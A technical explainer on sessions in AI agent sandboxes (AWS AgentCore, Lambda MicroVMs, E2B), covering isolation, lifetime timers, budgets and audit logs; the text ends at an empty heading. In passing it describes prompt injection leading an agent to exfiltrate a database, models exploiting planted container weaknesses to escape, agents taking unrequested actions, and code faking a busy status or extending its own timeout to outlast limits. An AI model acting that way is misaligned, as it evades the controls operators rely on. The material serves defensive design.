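# Sessions in agent sandboxes: isolation, lifetime limits, budgets and audit trails

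## What a session is and what its limits protect against

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. An agent sandbox is a restricted machine or container in which the agent's commands and code run. It is restricted because the model writes those commands on the spot, often with no person checking them, and because agents read material from strangers (web pages, bug reports, other people's code) that can steer what they do next. Several companies sell or host sandboxes, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Vercel, Cloudflare and E2B, while Anthropic and OpenAI run agent services that use them. These products mostly organise work by session, giving each session an ID and attaching isolation, time limits, spending limits or records to that ID. "Session" means different things in different products,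 so customers learn very little from a rule such as "sessions end after an hour" unless they know what ends.

### The agent loop

The language model only takes in text and returns text. A separate program, the harness, connects it to the machine. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test in a code repository. The harness sends the model the request and a description of the tools it may use. The model proposes a command, such as one that runs the test suite. The harness checks the command against its rules, asks a person for approval if the rules require it, and passes the command to the sandbox. The sandbox runs it and returns the output, which the harness adds to the conversation before calling the model again. The model uses the error message in the output to propose its next step, opening the file where the error arose. This cycle repeats until the model answers without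 requesting a tool or the harness stops it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar repository task to show how much of the work falls to the harness, which orders the steps, validates outputs and manages failures.

Each call to the model is a turn. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, the guide to a beta feature of its developer kit, distinguishes a turn from a shell command. The difference matters for limits because a single turn can start a command that runs for an hour.

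The harness can run inside the sandbox or outside it. OpenAI considers running it inside convenient for prototypes, but this puts code that the model wrote next to the program that is supposed to supervise it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an initial design that kept the loop, the record and the working files in one container, so when the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic then moved the loop and the record out, and the sandbox became a tool like any other, which takes a command and returns text. If a container dies, the model sees an error and can try again in a new one. Different companies can also run the different parts. E2B's *Claude Managed Agents* describes an arrangement in which Anthropic runs the loop and E2B supplies the machine that executes the commands.

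### Three things called a session

In Amazon's AgentCore Runtime, a service for hosting agents, a session is a leased environment. An environment is one running instance of a sandbox, including its processes, memory and files at a given time. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, the first request with a new session ID starts a dedicated virtual machine, and later requests with the same ID reach that machine while it runs. Hightower, who writes a newsletter on harness engineering, calls this "a microVM lease". If a request arrives after the machine is gone, AWS creates a new environment under the same ID.

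Vercel's *Persistence*, as updated in September 2026, describes a sandbox as a named object that lasts through many starts and stops. Each start begins a new session.

Anthropic's engineers treat a session as a durable log of everything that happened. The harness can add entries to the log but can't change earlier ones. The log is separate from any machine the session uses, and Anthropic keeps it on its own servers, where customers can fetch the full event history. OpenAI's hosted Agents API also separates the session from the machine, so OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle* warns developers that deleting the session does not stop the machine.

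The repair job could also stretch over two days. On Monday at 2 p.m. the developer sets the task. The agent copies the repository into its sandbox, finds the fault and edits four files. At 4 p.m. it asks whether it may change a function that other teams use, but the developer has gone home. The machine sits idle, and after a while the provider saves its files and shuts it down. On Tuesday at 9 a.m. the developer says yes, a machine starts from the saved files, and by 10 a.m. the agent has run the tests and opened a pull request (a proposal to merge its changes). On Friday a colleague wants to know why the function changed.

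| Meaning of "session" | Sessions in this job | Start and end |
|---|---|---|
| Leased environment | One ID, two leases | Monday 2 p.m. to the evening shutdown; Tuesday 9 a.m. to the next shutdown |
| One boot of a longer-lived machine | Two sessions of one sandbox | The same hours, while the sandbox itself lasts from Monday until someone deletes it |
| Record of events | One | Monday 2 p.m. until someone deletes it, including the night when no machine was running |

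The files may be lost overnight. In AgentCore they are deleted with the machine unless the customer has set up storage for them, so Tuesday's agent would have to copy the repository and make Monday's edits again. The record might still list those edits in full, but the test suite needs the files themselves.

The meaning of "session" varies, even within one company. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* defines a session as a running agent instance, while the engineering post defines it as the log. OpenAI's developer kit uses "sandbox session" for the live environment and "session" alone for the message history. In Cloudflare's *Sessions*, dated August 2026, a session is a shell inside a sandbox, with its own working directory and variables. All the sessions in a sandbox share its files and processes, so a developer who gave two customers separate sessions in the same sandbox would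 give them access to each other's files.

### Stopping, saving and copying an environment

Two timers limit how long most environments run. The idle timeout is how long an environment can go without activity before the provider pauses or ends it. This timeout stopped the machine on Monday evening. The maximum lifetime is how long an environment can exist before the provider ends it, even if it is busy, so it can cut an agent off in the middle of an edit.

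Each provider decides what counts as activity. Under the *IdlePolicy* for AWS Lambda MicroVMs, an environment is idle when it receives no requests from outside. An environment running a long test therefore counts as idle if nobody contacts it, even when its processor is busy.

Pausing an environment means stopping it while keeping its state, and resuming it means continuing once from that state. Persistence means that files, memory or both survive after an environment stops. In the example, the files are the repository and the agent's edits, and the memory holds whatever was running, such as a test server or a half-finished calculation. According to AWS, Lambda MicroVMs resume with memory and disk intact. Vercel also calls the next start a resume, but it saves only the files, so any server the agent had started must be started again.

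A snapshot is a saved copy of an environment's files, or of its files and memory. Restoring means returning an environment or an agent to an earlier saved state. If the agent wrecks the repository on Tuesday, the developer can restore Monday's snapshot. Forking means starting two or more environments or agents from one saved state, for instance to try two repairs side by side. Vercel's customers can restore a sandbox by pointing it at an earlier snapshot, and fork one with a command that creates a new sandbox from an existing one.

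Restoring a snapshot can revert only what is inside the sandbox. It cannot undo external effects, such as payments and sent messages. For example, a pull request that the agent opened on Tuesday stays open after the files are restored to Monday's version. The environment is also only part of the agent. OpenAI's guide separates the saved workspace from the harness's state, which includes the conversation and pending approvals. If someone restores Monday's files but keeps Tuesday's conversation, the model will reason about edits that no longer exist.

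### What a process must break through

Providers run many sandboxes on one physical machine, the host. The host's kernel, the core of its operating system, controls memory, files and network connections, and programs access these through system calls to the kernel. How well one customer's code is isolated from another's depends largely on what handles those calls.

A container is a group of processes to which the host's kernel shows only part of the machine. All the containers on a host make their system calls to that same kernel. As the developers of gVisor, an open-source alternative, put it, the process is one system call away from compromising the host. One exploitable bug in the part of the kernel the process can reach may be enough, and an attacker who controls the host can also reach the other containers. The software that sets up containers adds more bugs. Rashidi (2026), in *The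 Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites Leaky Vessels, a flaw in runc, a widely used program for starting containers. A leftover reference to a directory on the host let a crafted container escape to the host's files. Maintainers have since patched the flaw. The attacker could also be the agent itself. Rashidi's survey includes SandboxEscapeBench, in which researchers planted known kinds of container weakness and found that capable models could locate and exploit them. Results from planted weaknesses are weak evidence of how often a well-kept container fails, but they show that finding such a weakness no longer takes a human expert.

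gVisor puts a second kernel, written from scratch, between the process and the host. It intercepts every system call and handles it in its own code. When a process asks for its own process number, for example, gVisor looks the number up in a table it keeps and answers without involving the host at all. Some requests do need the host, and for those gVisor makes a small set of calls on its own account. To get out, an attacker has to exploit both gVisor and the host's kernel, which share no code.

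A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel that starts quickly enough to be used for a single session. A process that takes over this kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To reach the host, it must also break the host software that runs the virtual machine, behind a boundary that the processor helps to enforce. Conventional virtual machines offer the same separation but take minutes to start, according to InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution*. The paper *Firecracker* reports that Firecracker, the software behind Amazon's microVMs, takes less than 125 milliseconds from start to running application code, with a memory overhead under 5 megabytes. This makes it practical for a provider to run one machine per session. InfoQ lists Amazon and Microsoft's Azure as using microVMs for this kind of work, Google's Kubernetes service as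 using gVisor, and Cloudflare as using containers.

With a plain container, only the shared kernel separates two customers, and the other designs add a second barrier. It is harder to say whether gVisor or a microVM isolates better. gVisor's developers, who have a stake in the answer, call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but in gVisor's *Security Model* they point out that the host-side code that imitates hardware for a virtual machine can have exploitable bugs too. Neither design reliably stops side channels, in which one program infers another's data from traces left in a shared processor. Defending against them depends on the hardware and the host's software.

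### Four harms, and the control for each

Isolation is meant to stop one user's data from reaching another. It works at the boundary of the environment and does nothing about what the customer has put inside. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* states that any code running in the microVM can obtain the credentials of the role the customer assigned to it. If a file in the repository contains hidden instructions (prompt injection), the agent might follow them, use its credential to read a customer database and send the contents to an outside address that its network rules permit, all without breaching the microVM. Anthropic keeps tokens where code in the sandbox cannot reach them and has a proxy outside make the authorised calls. That prevents theft of the token, but the agent can still use the proxy to do anything the token permits. It may do so even without an attacker.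 Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. AWS also relies on the customer's application to track which user owns which session ID. If the application mixes them up, one user's request goes to another user's environment even though the isolation is intact.

Lifetime limits are meant to stop a compromised agent from staying active. If an attacker has taken over the environment, ending it kills the attacker's processes along with the agent's. The maximum lifetime matters more here than the idle timeout, since an attacker may be able to generate enough activity to keep the environment from counting as idle. A lifetime limit doesn't protect against threats that outlast the machine. A malicious program among the saved files returns when the next environment starts from them. A stolen credential may work from anywhere,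 and Anthropic's engineers point out that an attacker who obtained the tokens in their earlier design could have used them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Rashidi describes a related problem, lingering authority, in which a permission for one subtask stays valid after the subtask is over. PORTICO, a system in the same survey, issues time-limited permissions and withdraws each one when its subtask closes. Without a similar control, permissions granted during a session can outlast the machine.

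Budgets limit runaway loops, in which an agent whose repair keeps failing may run the same tests and call the model again and again, with every call costing money. Rashidi notes that OWASP, a group that publishes lists of common software risks, includes unbounded resource consumption in its top ten for language-model applications. This is evidence that practitioners are concerned about the problem, but not of how often it happens. A lifetime limit on the environment is a poor substitute for a budget because the loop runs in the harness. If the harness is outside the sandbox, shutting down the machine only produces an error message, and the model may request another machine. OpenAI's sample code caps the number of turns instead, which stops the loop but not an hour-long command launched in a single turn. A budget also stops an agent at the same figure whether it is stuck or nearly done with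 a hard job, possibly leaving half the files edited. Some of the worst actions use little of the budget, since deleting a production database can take a single command.

An audit trail records actions that nobody could otherwise reconstruct, such as the changed function that the colleague asks about on Friday. It has to let a person establish what the agent did, when, and under whose authority. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (June 2026) lists every model call, tool call and result among the contents of the company's session log, and says that this is enough to reconstruct a run. In AgentCore, one AWS log records who called the service and another records which command ran, and an investigator joins them by request ID. Such records are safer outside the sandbox, as OpenAI's guide suggests, because an agent that controls the machine could otherwise alter them. An audit trail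 doesn't prevent any actions, and its detail depends on where the recording happens. When the agent runs a script, the harness can log the command and the text that came back. The files the script read and the addresses it contacted appear only if something in the sandbox or on its network was recording them.

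## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: one microVM per session and two timers

To host an agent on AgentCore Runtime, a customer uploads the agent's code to create what AWS calls a runtime. AWS runs a separate copy of the code for each session, each in its own microVM. The uploaded code normally includes the harness, so shutting down the microVM also stops the agent's loop. If nobody intervenes, two timers determine when the microVM shuts down.

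### From the first request to a cleared machine

The customer's application normally generates the session ID, which should have at least 33 characters. If the first request has no ID, AgentCore generates one, according to AWS's *microVMs*. If later requests omit the ID, each may go to a new microVM without the agent's earlier work.

An application can send the agent a prompt or, since March 2026, run a shell command directly. Both use the same container and files, so after the agent edits code, the application can run the test suite itself without paying for a model call.

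While the microVM exists, AWS counts the session as active when it is handling a request, running a command or doing background work, and as idle otherwise. AgentCore detects requests and commands automatically, but the agent's code must report background work by answering AWS's health checks with the status "HealthyBusy". If an agent starts a two-hour build in the background and its code doesn't report it, AgentCore treats the session as idle and may shut down the microVM before the build finishes. Code that is stuck or controlled by an attacker can also keep reporting that it is busy, which prevents the idle timeout from ending the session.

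An idle session keeps its memory and files while it waits for the next request. The microVM ends when it has been idle for too long, reaches its maximum lifetime, fails its health checks or receives a stop request from the customer. AWS then destroys the whole machine and clears its memory so that nothing is left for another session to read. AWS calls this state "Terminated" on one page and "Stopped" on another, and "Stopped" is the better word because the session ID stays valid until the customer deletes the runtime.

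If the agent keeps the conversation history only on the machine, by default it loses that history along with the machine's files. AWS offers a separate service, AgentCore Memory, for conversations and user preferences that must last longer.

### The two timers

The customer sets both timers on the runtime, and AgentCore applies them separately to each session. The values below come from AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*, as of late November 2026. "Instances" are a longer-lived type of machine that AWS introduced in August.

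| | `idleRuntimeSessionTimeout` | `maxLifetime` |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 900 seconds (15 minutes) | 28,800 seconds (8 hours) |
| Range for microVMs | 60 to 28,800 seconds | 60 to 28,800 seconds |
| Range for Instances | 60 to 1,209,600 seconds (14 days) | 60 to 1,209,600 seconds (14 days) |
| Effect of a new request | Resets the timer | None; the timer runs from the machine's creation |

The limits have already changed once. In early June 2026, AWS's *LifecycleConfiguration* gave 28,800 seconds as the maximum for both fields, with no exception.

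AgentCore returns a validation error if either value is out of range or the idle timeout is longer than the maximum lifetime. If the customer sets only a maximum lifetime, and it is 900 seconds or less, AgentCore uses that value for both timers. Because the settings belong to the runtime, a company that wants strict limits for the public and looser ones for its staff needs two runtimes.

Termination can take up to 15 seconds, which AWS attributes to logging and to processes finishing. This might be long enough to write a small file, but an agent with hours of work in memory needs to save it before termination begins.

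### Requests every ten minutes

Suppose a user starts a session at 9:00 with the default settings of 900 and 28,800 seconds, then sends a request every ten minutes.

| Time | Event | Time since last request | Age of the microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | First request; AgentCore creates a microVM | 0 | 0 |
| 9:10 to 16:50 | 47 more requests | Never more than 600 seconds | Up to 28,200 seconds |
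| 17:00 | The microVM reaches its maximum lifetime | 600 seconds | 28,800 seconds |
| 17:01 | Next request, a minute late, under the same ID; AgentCore creates a new microVM | 0 | 0 |

The gaps are always shorter than 15 minutes, so the idle timeout never triggers and the machine runs until 17:00, when it reaches its maximum lifetime and shuts down even if the agent is busy. A 20-minute test run started at 16:50 would be cut off halfway. If the user had stopped after a short request at noon, the machine would have shut down at about 12:15.

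The new microVM gets its own eight hours, until 1:01 a.m., and the user could continue the session this way for weeks. So `maxLifetime` limits how long any one process can keep running, including an attacker's, but not how long a session lasts or how much it costs.

It also affects how quickly a fix to the agent's code takes effect. AWS keeps each running microVM on the version it started with. If the customer fixes a dangerous bug at 9:05, this user's session will keep running the faulty version until 17:00 unless somebody stops it.

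### What AWS leaves to the customer

AgentCore checks whether the caller may use the runtime and whether the session ID has the right format. It does not check that the session belongs to the caller, according to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*.

A company's website may send every customer's requests through a single AWS identity. If the website also accepts session IDs from the browser, a logged-in customer who knows another customer's session ID can send a request into that person's session. AWS therefore tells developers to work out the ID on their own server from the user's login and never to trust one that the browser supplies. A random ID would at least be hard to guess, but one of AWS's own code samples builds the ID from a user number and a conversation number, with a comment suggesting a random ID as an alternative.

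For deployments that need high security, AWS recommends giving each user or group of users a separate AWS identity. This separates them only if their identities can use different runtimes. AWS checks permission for the runtime as a whole, so two identities with access to the same runtime could still reach each other's sessions if the application mixed up the session IDs.

AWS also leaves the application to limit how many sessions each user can have. Every new session ID starts another microVM, so a small bug can start many of them. If an application generated a new ID for every request and received one request per second, about 900 microVMs would be idle at any moment under the default timeout.

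Each microVM runs a small server that manages the session's lifecycle and storage and can provide shell access. Code in the microVM can reach this server over the local network address, so AWS advises customers not to give agents unrestricted access to that address. An agent that misused the server could disrupt its own session or open a shell in it, but AWS says the damage cannot spread to other sessions.

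### Stopping a runaway session

A customer can end a session early with a StopRuntimeSession request. AWS's *Stop a running session* says that this terminates the session immediately and cuts off any response in progress. The caller needs permission to stop sessions, the runtime's identifier and the session ID. AWS recommends that applications track their active sessions, and its sample code keeps the session IDs in a list in the program's memory. If the program crashes, it loses the list while the microVMs keep running.

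In *Issues with Memory Management in AgentCore*, an anonymous repost of a forum thread, a user complained that memory was still in use after a minute without requests, despite a 60-second idle timeout, and that AWS provided no way to retrieve the active sessions. Another participant wrote that if a session gets stuck and you don't have its ID, you can only wait, and that deleting the runtime doesn't stop its sessions either. This is weak evidence because nobody can check who these people were or how they had set up their agents. The memory reading may also have a cause other than a fault, such as code that reported a busy status or a delay in the measurements.

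AWS's documentation supports the complaint about deletion, at least for V2, the newer version of the platform. V2 starts each microVM from a saved snapshot of the prepared agent, so many sessions begin from the same machine state. When a customer deletes a runtime, AWS can take up to eight hours to delete the snapshot, because sessions already running from it continue until they end.

A customer who has lost a session ID may still be able to find it in CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests to its services. If the customer had turned on logging for agent invocations, CloudTrail would have recorded the session ID each time someone invoked an agent, and the customer could look up recent IDs and stop those sessions. Otherwise, a session can keep running until it reaches its maximum lifetime, so it makes sense to set that limit well below eight hours for agents that normally finish in ten minutes.

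Neither timer limits spending, so a runaway loop can run up a large bill within its eight hours. AWS documents other caps, but each covers only part of the problem. Its managed harness, for customers who don't want to write their own loop, limits each invocation. An April 2026 copy of the documentation lists defaults of 75 cycles of reasoning and action and 3,600 seconds, along with a token limit that is off by default. Because the cycle limit applies to each invocation separately, the user who sent 48 requests before 17:00 could have used up to 3,600 cycles (48 × 75) on one microVM.

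AWS also lets customers set a budget on a payment session. According to AWS's *Create a payment session*, this budget limits what the agent buys from others, and AWS refuses further payments once the agent reaches it. The budget does not cover the agent's own computing and model calls. AWS's general advice on controlling agent costs is to enforce limits outside the agent's loop. That advice applies strongly to AgentCore, because a counter in the customer's harness sits in the same microVM as the code the model writes.

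### Files that outlast the microVM

In March 2026, AWS previewed managed session storage, which gives each session a directory that persists after the microVM ends. The directory can hold up to 1 gigabyte, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026). AgentCore copies files to durable storage while the agent works and writes any remaining changes during shutdown. After shutdown, the next request with the same session ID starts a new microVM that opens the same directory.

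This would save the repair job from the previous section. The agent asks its question at 4 p.m. on Monday, and with the default timeout its microVM is gone by about 4:15. When the developer answers on Tuesday morning, AgentCore starts a new microVM that has the repository and Monday's edits, provided the agent kept them in the persistent directory, but any programs that were running are lost. AWS's sample code stores the conversation in the same directory, which is sensible because the files and the conversation are then kept or lost together.

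AgentCore deletes the stored files after 14 days without a request or when the runtime is updated, according to AWS's *File system configurations for AgentCore Runtime*. If a colleague deploys a new version of the agent on Monday evening, the developer's session will start on Tuesday with an empty directory. A team that updates its agent every day therefore can't rely on session storage overnight. The agent should push important work to a repository or another outside store before it waits for an answer.

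Since May 2026, customers have also been able to attach their own file systems, which have no 14-day limit, survive updates, and can be used by several sessions at once. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports bring-your-own file system* (2026) presents this sharing as a benefit, since one agent can produce data that another uses. Sharing also creates a path between sessions that separate microVMs had kept apart. If two customers' sessions open the same folder, one customer's agent can read what the other's wrote there, and a malicious file from one session can reach the other.

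AWS added a partial remedy in November. According to its *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), customers on V2 can attach a storage bucket and give each session its own folder by including the session ID in the folder path. With a fixed path, all sessions still share one folder.

### Fourteen days, and several agents under one ID

AWS introduced Instances in August 2026 for agents that need special hardware, such as graphics processors, or more than the eight hours a microVM allows. An Instances session runs on an ordinary Amazon EC2 virtual machine in the customer's own AWS account. AWS's *Instances* gives a maximum session length of 14 days. AWS lists the same default timers for both types, so a customer who wants the full 14 days has to raise `maxLifetime` on the runtime and, if it is lower there, in the capacity provider, the template that defines the machines.

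When a session reaches its limit, AWS ends the machine but keeps any disks the customer has configured as persistent. The next request with the same session ID starts a new machine and reattaches those disks. A stopped session can therefore continue with its files, but deleting a session also removes its disks.

Idle time is also billed differently. InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* reports that AWS charges for microVMs by the processor time and memory they use, while Instances cost the normal EC2 rate plus a management fee. InfoQ cites a cost analysis by eCorpIT that puts the break-even point at roughly 24% sustained processor use, before discounts. Agents that spend most of their time waiting for a model or a person would fall below that, so microVMs are usually cheaper for them. The exception, available since November 2026, is that customers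 on V2 can choose a fixed baseline of processor and memory for their microVMs at a lower rate, which they pay until the session ends, even while it is idle.

Instances also change what the session ID isolates. If two runtimes use the same capacity provider, sending each a request with the same session ID puts both agents on the same machine, where they share files. A coding agent and a testing agent could then work on one copy of a repository without sending it back and forth.

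AWS warns that these agents are not isolated from each other, even when they run in separate containers. Any code on the machine can read the credentials of every agent there. Suppose the testing agent can only read the repository, while the coding agent can also deploy to production. If a malicious web page takes over the testing agent, the attacker can use the coding agent's credentials to deploy to production. Each agent effectively has the combined permissions of all agents in the session, so AWS says that agents with different permissions should not share a session.

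Since November, customers have also been able to run an agent on an Instance with elevated privileges, which on Linux means full control of the operating system. Such an agent gets the machine to itself. It can stop the programs that manage the session or collect its logs, but AgentCore can still terminate the machine from outside.

### AWS Lambda MicroVMs

AWS sells a second sandbox product, Lambda MicroVMs, that is easy to confuse with AgentCore. Launched in June 2026, it gives customers a machine with its own web address, and they supply the agent themselves. It can suspend an idle machine and resume it when a request arrives. InfoQ reports that the site DevelopersIO tested this with a small web application in Tokyo and found its state intact after the pause.

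These machines also have a limit of eight hours, which AWS says includes both running and suspended time. If the repair job ran on a Lambda MicroVM that started at 2 p.m. on Monday, AWS would terminate the machine by 10 p.m., even if it had been suspended since shortly after 4 p.m., and the job could not be resumed from it on Tuesday morning. Suspension is useful for a lunch break or an afternoon of meetings, but an agent that waits overnight for approval needs its files saved somewhere else.

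| | AgentCore microVM | AgentCore Instance | Lambda MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest life of one machine | 8 hours | 14 days | 8 hours, including suspended time |
| After the idle timeout | AWS ends the machine | AWS ends the machine | AWS can suspend it with its memory and disk |
| What can survive the machine's end | Session storage or shared files, if configured | Persistent disks, if configured | Only what the customer saved elsewhere |
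| A request after the machine's end | Starts a new machine under the same ID | Starts a new machine under the same ID | Cannot resume the old machine |

While a Lambda MicroVM is suspended, the customer pays for snapshot storage but not for compute, so long pauses within the eight hours are cheap.

Customers can also use Lambda MicroVMs to run commands for Anthropic's managed agents, with one machine for each Claude session. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* recommends turning off automatic resumption, allowing no suspended time, and setting a maximum duration to limit stuck sessions. This limit is weaker than AgentCore's `maxLifetime` in one respect, because ending the machine doesn't end the agent's loop, which runs at Anthropic. The page also includes a command that lists the customer's running MicroVMs with their IDs, states and start times, so an operator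 can find a machine that has been running too long even if they haven't kept their own list.

### What AWS records under a session ID

CloudTrail's record of a request to an agent contains the caller's AWS identity, the session ID, the time and the network address. An investigator can use these records to look for a session that one identity created and another later entered. If a company sends all its users' requests through one identity, CloudTrail can't show which user made a request, so the company has to keep its own record of which user had which session.

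CloudWatch, AWS's service for application logs, stores the text of shell commands sent as requests to AgentCore. An agent's code can also open a shell inside the microVM, as it would to run the tests in the repair job. AgentCore receives no separate request for those commands, so the agent's code has to log them. Traces can fill some of this gap. They are timed records of the steps in a run, such as model calls and tool calls, and customers can look them up by session. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), complete traces have been available in under ten seconds since April 2026, soon enough for an alarm to catch many runaway loops while they are still running.

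AgentCore's browser tool, which lets an agent use websites, can also record network traffic and console messages, according to AWS's *Session management* preview documentation from September 2025. The documentation also describes a live view whose address contains the browser session's ID. AWS listed a 30-day retention period for the session data.

A session ID doesn't always identify a single machine or a single agent. The user who worked past 17:00 left entries from two microVMs under one ID, and an investigator would need the times to tell them apart. On an Instance, several agents can share an ID and use each other's credentials. A log entry with the coding agent's role therefore doesn't prove that the coding agent took the action. AWS also warns that the logs and metrics from a machine may be incomplete if an agent on it has elevated privileges.

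## E2B: pausing and resuming a machine with its memory

When AgentCore ends a microVM, every running program stops permanently, even if the customer has arranged to keep the files. E2B can save the memory as well, so a customer can pause a sandbox in the middle of a calculation and resume it a month later, and the program continues from where it stopped. The sandbox keeps the same ID throughout. E2B says a sandbox "is not session-scoped", and its time limits apply to the sandbox regardless of which conversation or task is using it.

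### The states of a sandbox

E2B's *Sandbox persistence* lists four states: running, paused, killed and, for a moment while E2B makes a separate copy of the machine, "snapshotting".

| From | Trigger | To |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The customer creates a sandbox | Running |
| Running | A pause request, or the timeout if the customer chose pausing | Paused, with files and memory saved |
| Paused | A connect request, or activity if automatic resumption is on | Running, under the same ID |
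| Running | A snapshot request | Snapshotting, then running again |
| Running | A kill request, or the timeout by default | Killed, with no way back |
| Paused | A kill request | Killed, with no way back |

Pausing takes about 4 seconds per gibibyte (GiB) of memory, and resuming takes about one second. A machine with 8 GiB therefore takes about half a minute to pause.

A pause can also fail if the host is still finishing an earlier snapshot of the same sandbox. E2B then refuses the request and leaves the sandbox running, so the customer's program has to try again. If an automatic pause fails this way, E2B retries for about two minutes past the timeout, then saves the files and drops the memory. E2B says this never happens under normal conditions, and in late 2026 it was still introducing the behaviour region by region. An agent should still write important results to disk in case the memory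 is lost.

### The timeout and what moves it

Every sandbox has a timeout, five minutes by default. When the timeout expires, E2B kills the sandbox unless the customer set it at creation to pause instead.

This timer differs from both of AgentCore's. E2B's *How long does a sandbox live?* describes it as a period of running time, so it counts down even while the sandbox is busy, but the customer's program can keep extending it. With the default settings, E2B would kill the repair job's sandbox at 2:05 p.m. on Monday, probably before the agent had found the fault. A customer who wants an idle timeout has to write a program that renews the timer whenever the user or the agent does something.

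| Action | Effect on the timeout |
|---|---|
| `setTimeout` | Replaces the remaining time with a new value, counted from the call; can shorten it |
| `connect` | Keeps the later of the current expiry and the requested one (five minutes from now by default); never shortens it |
| Automatic pause | Takes effect when the timeout runs out, and again each time a resumed sandbox times out |
| Automatic resume | Starts a new countdown of five minutes, or the original timeout if that was longer |

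According to E2B's *Set sandbox timeout*, each `setTimeout` call overwrites the previous value. `connect` can extend the timeout but not shorten it, which matters when several programs use one sandbox. If an agent's sandbox has 20 minutes left and a monitoring tool connects with the default timeout of five minutes, the agent still has 20 minutes. If the sandbox had one minute left, connecting would raise that to five. This rule is recent; in mid-2026, E2B's *Sandbox persistence* described connecting as a reset, so the monitoring tool would have cut the agent's 20 minutes to five.

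E2B separately limits how long a sandbox can run without a pause. In late 2026, its *Billing & limits* listed a maximum of 1 hour on the free Hobby plan and 24 hours on the Pro plan, which costs $150 a month. Enterprise customers have custom limits.

Connections can end earlier than either limit. A harness running a long command usually keeps a stream open for its output, and E2B doesn't guarantee that a stream will last more than an hour. If the stream drops, the command keeps running and the harness can reattach to the command. E2B's developer kit reports different errors for a lost connection and an ended sandbox. A harness that confused the two might start a second sandbox and run the command again while the first was still running it.

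### Ten days under a 24-hour limit

Pausing and resuming a sandbox resets its continuous running time to zero. For example, a Pro customer's program could pause a sandbox after 23 hours and immediately resume it with a timeout long enough for another 23 hours, repeating this cycle for a total of ten pauses.

| Point in the job | Continuous running time | Total running time |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the first pause | 23 hours | 23 hours |
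| 23 hours after the first resume | 23 hours | 46 hours |
| 23 hours after the fifth resume | 23 hours | 138 hours |
| 23 hours after the tenth resume | 23 hours | 253 hours |

The sandbox runs for about ten and a half days under one ID without ever exceeding its limit. Each of the ten interruptions takes roughly 17 seconds, so together they take less than three minutes. A program started on the first Monday could still be running at the end, whereas AgentCore would have ended any process in a microVM after eight hours at most.

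If the customer left the sandbox paused for a week each time, it would be about 80 days old after the same 253 hours of running. The plan limits neither total running time nor total age. Blaxel, another sandbox provider, lets customers set a maximum lifetime counted from creation, with or without a separate idle limit. An E2B customer who wants to limit total age has to record when each sandbox began and kill it on time. E2B's pause notifications are a poor substitute for that record because, according to E2B, they give the start time of the current execution.

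When automatic pausing and resumption are both on, a paused sandbox wakes whenever the customer's program runs a command or reads a file in it, or when a web server inside it receives a request. According to E2B's *Auto-resume on request*, the sandbox keeps switching between running and paused for as long as activity arrives. The server's address is public, so strangers can keep waking the sandbox without any decision by the customer. A web crawler that visited once an hour would wake a sandbox with the default timeout 24 times a day, and the customer would pay for two hours of computing a day.

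### What comes back and what breaks

After a normal resume, the sandbox has the files, running processes and variables it had at the pause. In the repair job, the agent asks its question at 4 p.m. on Monday and the harness pauses the sandbox. When the developer answers on Tuesday, the harness connects to the sandbox, and about a second later the repository, the edits and the agent's test server are back. AWS's microVMs could not have kept the test server until Tuesday.

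E2B disconnects every outside client when it pauses a sandbox, and the clients must reconnect after the resume. Programs inside the sandbox can also have trouble with outside services. The test server's memory may still list a database connection as open on Tuesday even though the database closed it on Monday evening, and the error may not appear until the server sends its next query. Login tokens may also have expired overnight, so the agent should check that its programs still work before relying on them.

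If the harness crashes, a sandbox set to pause on timeout keeps its state, including memory, and the restarted harness can reconnect using the sandbox's ID. By default, E2B kills the sandbox when its timeout runs out, and the work is lost.

If the sandbox itself crashes, the customer needs a copy made earlier. E2B's *Sandbox snapshots* suggests taking a snapshot before a risky step, such as running untrusted code. If the step goes wrong, the customer can start a new sandbox from the snapshot.

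### Secrets, malicious processes and old software

Pausing a sandbox writes everything in its memory to storage, including data the developer never meant to save. An agent might load an API key for a single call and never write it to a file. If the sandbox pauses soon afterwards, the saved memory may still contain the key, and anyone who can resume the sandbox and inspect its processes may be able to recover it.

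The best protection is to keep the key out of the machine. E2B's *Secrets & Identity Overview* describes a service that stores customers' keys and adds them to web requests after the requests leave the sandbox, much like Anthropic's proxy. E2B lists the service as a private beta. Customers without access can use short-lived keys and replace any key that was in a sandbox when it paused. The customer's E2B API key should also stay outside the sandbox, because code that obtained it could extend its own sandbox's timeout.

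Pausing a machine suspends a malicious process but doesn't remove it, so the process continues when the machine resumes. Scanning the machine's files may miss a program that exists only in memory.

An E2B customer can resume a machine without its old processes by choosing a reboot, which ignores the saved memory and starts the machine from its disk. This removes a program that was only in memory, but a program that had added itself to the startup files would start again.

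The customer must then pause the rebooted sandbox before its timeout. E2B warns that otherwise the sandbox reverts to the earlier snapshot, "memory and all". The next ordinary connection would restore the malicious process, and the customer might think the reboot had failed to remove it.

Software in a paused sandbox also goes out of date. A sandbox paused in January and resumed in September still has January's packages, including any security flaws discovered since. E2B documents this problem for envd, the program that manages each sandbox from inside. By default, a long-paused sandbox keeps the envd version from its template (the definition it started from) and misses later fixes.

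E2B tells customers who want a newer version of envd to resume the sandbox, pause it again without saving memory, and resume it once more. This reboots the sandbox, which can bring in a newer envd but does not change the files, so the customer still has to update the other packages. If the customer updates packages without rebooting, a server that was already running may keep using the old code until the server restarts.

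### Paused until someone deletes it

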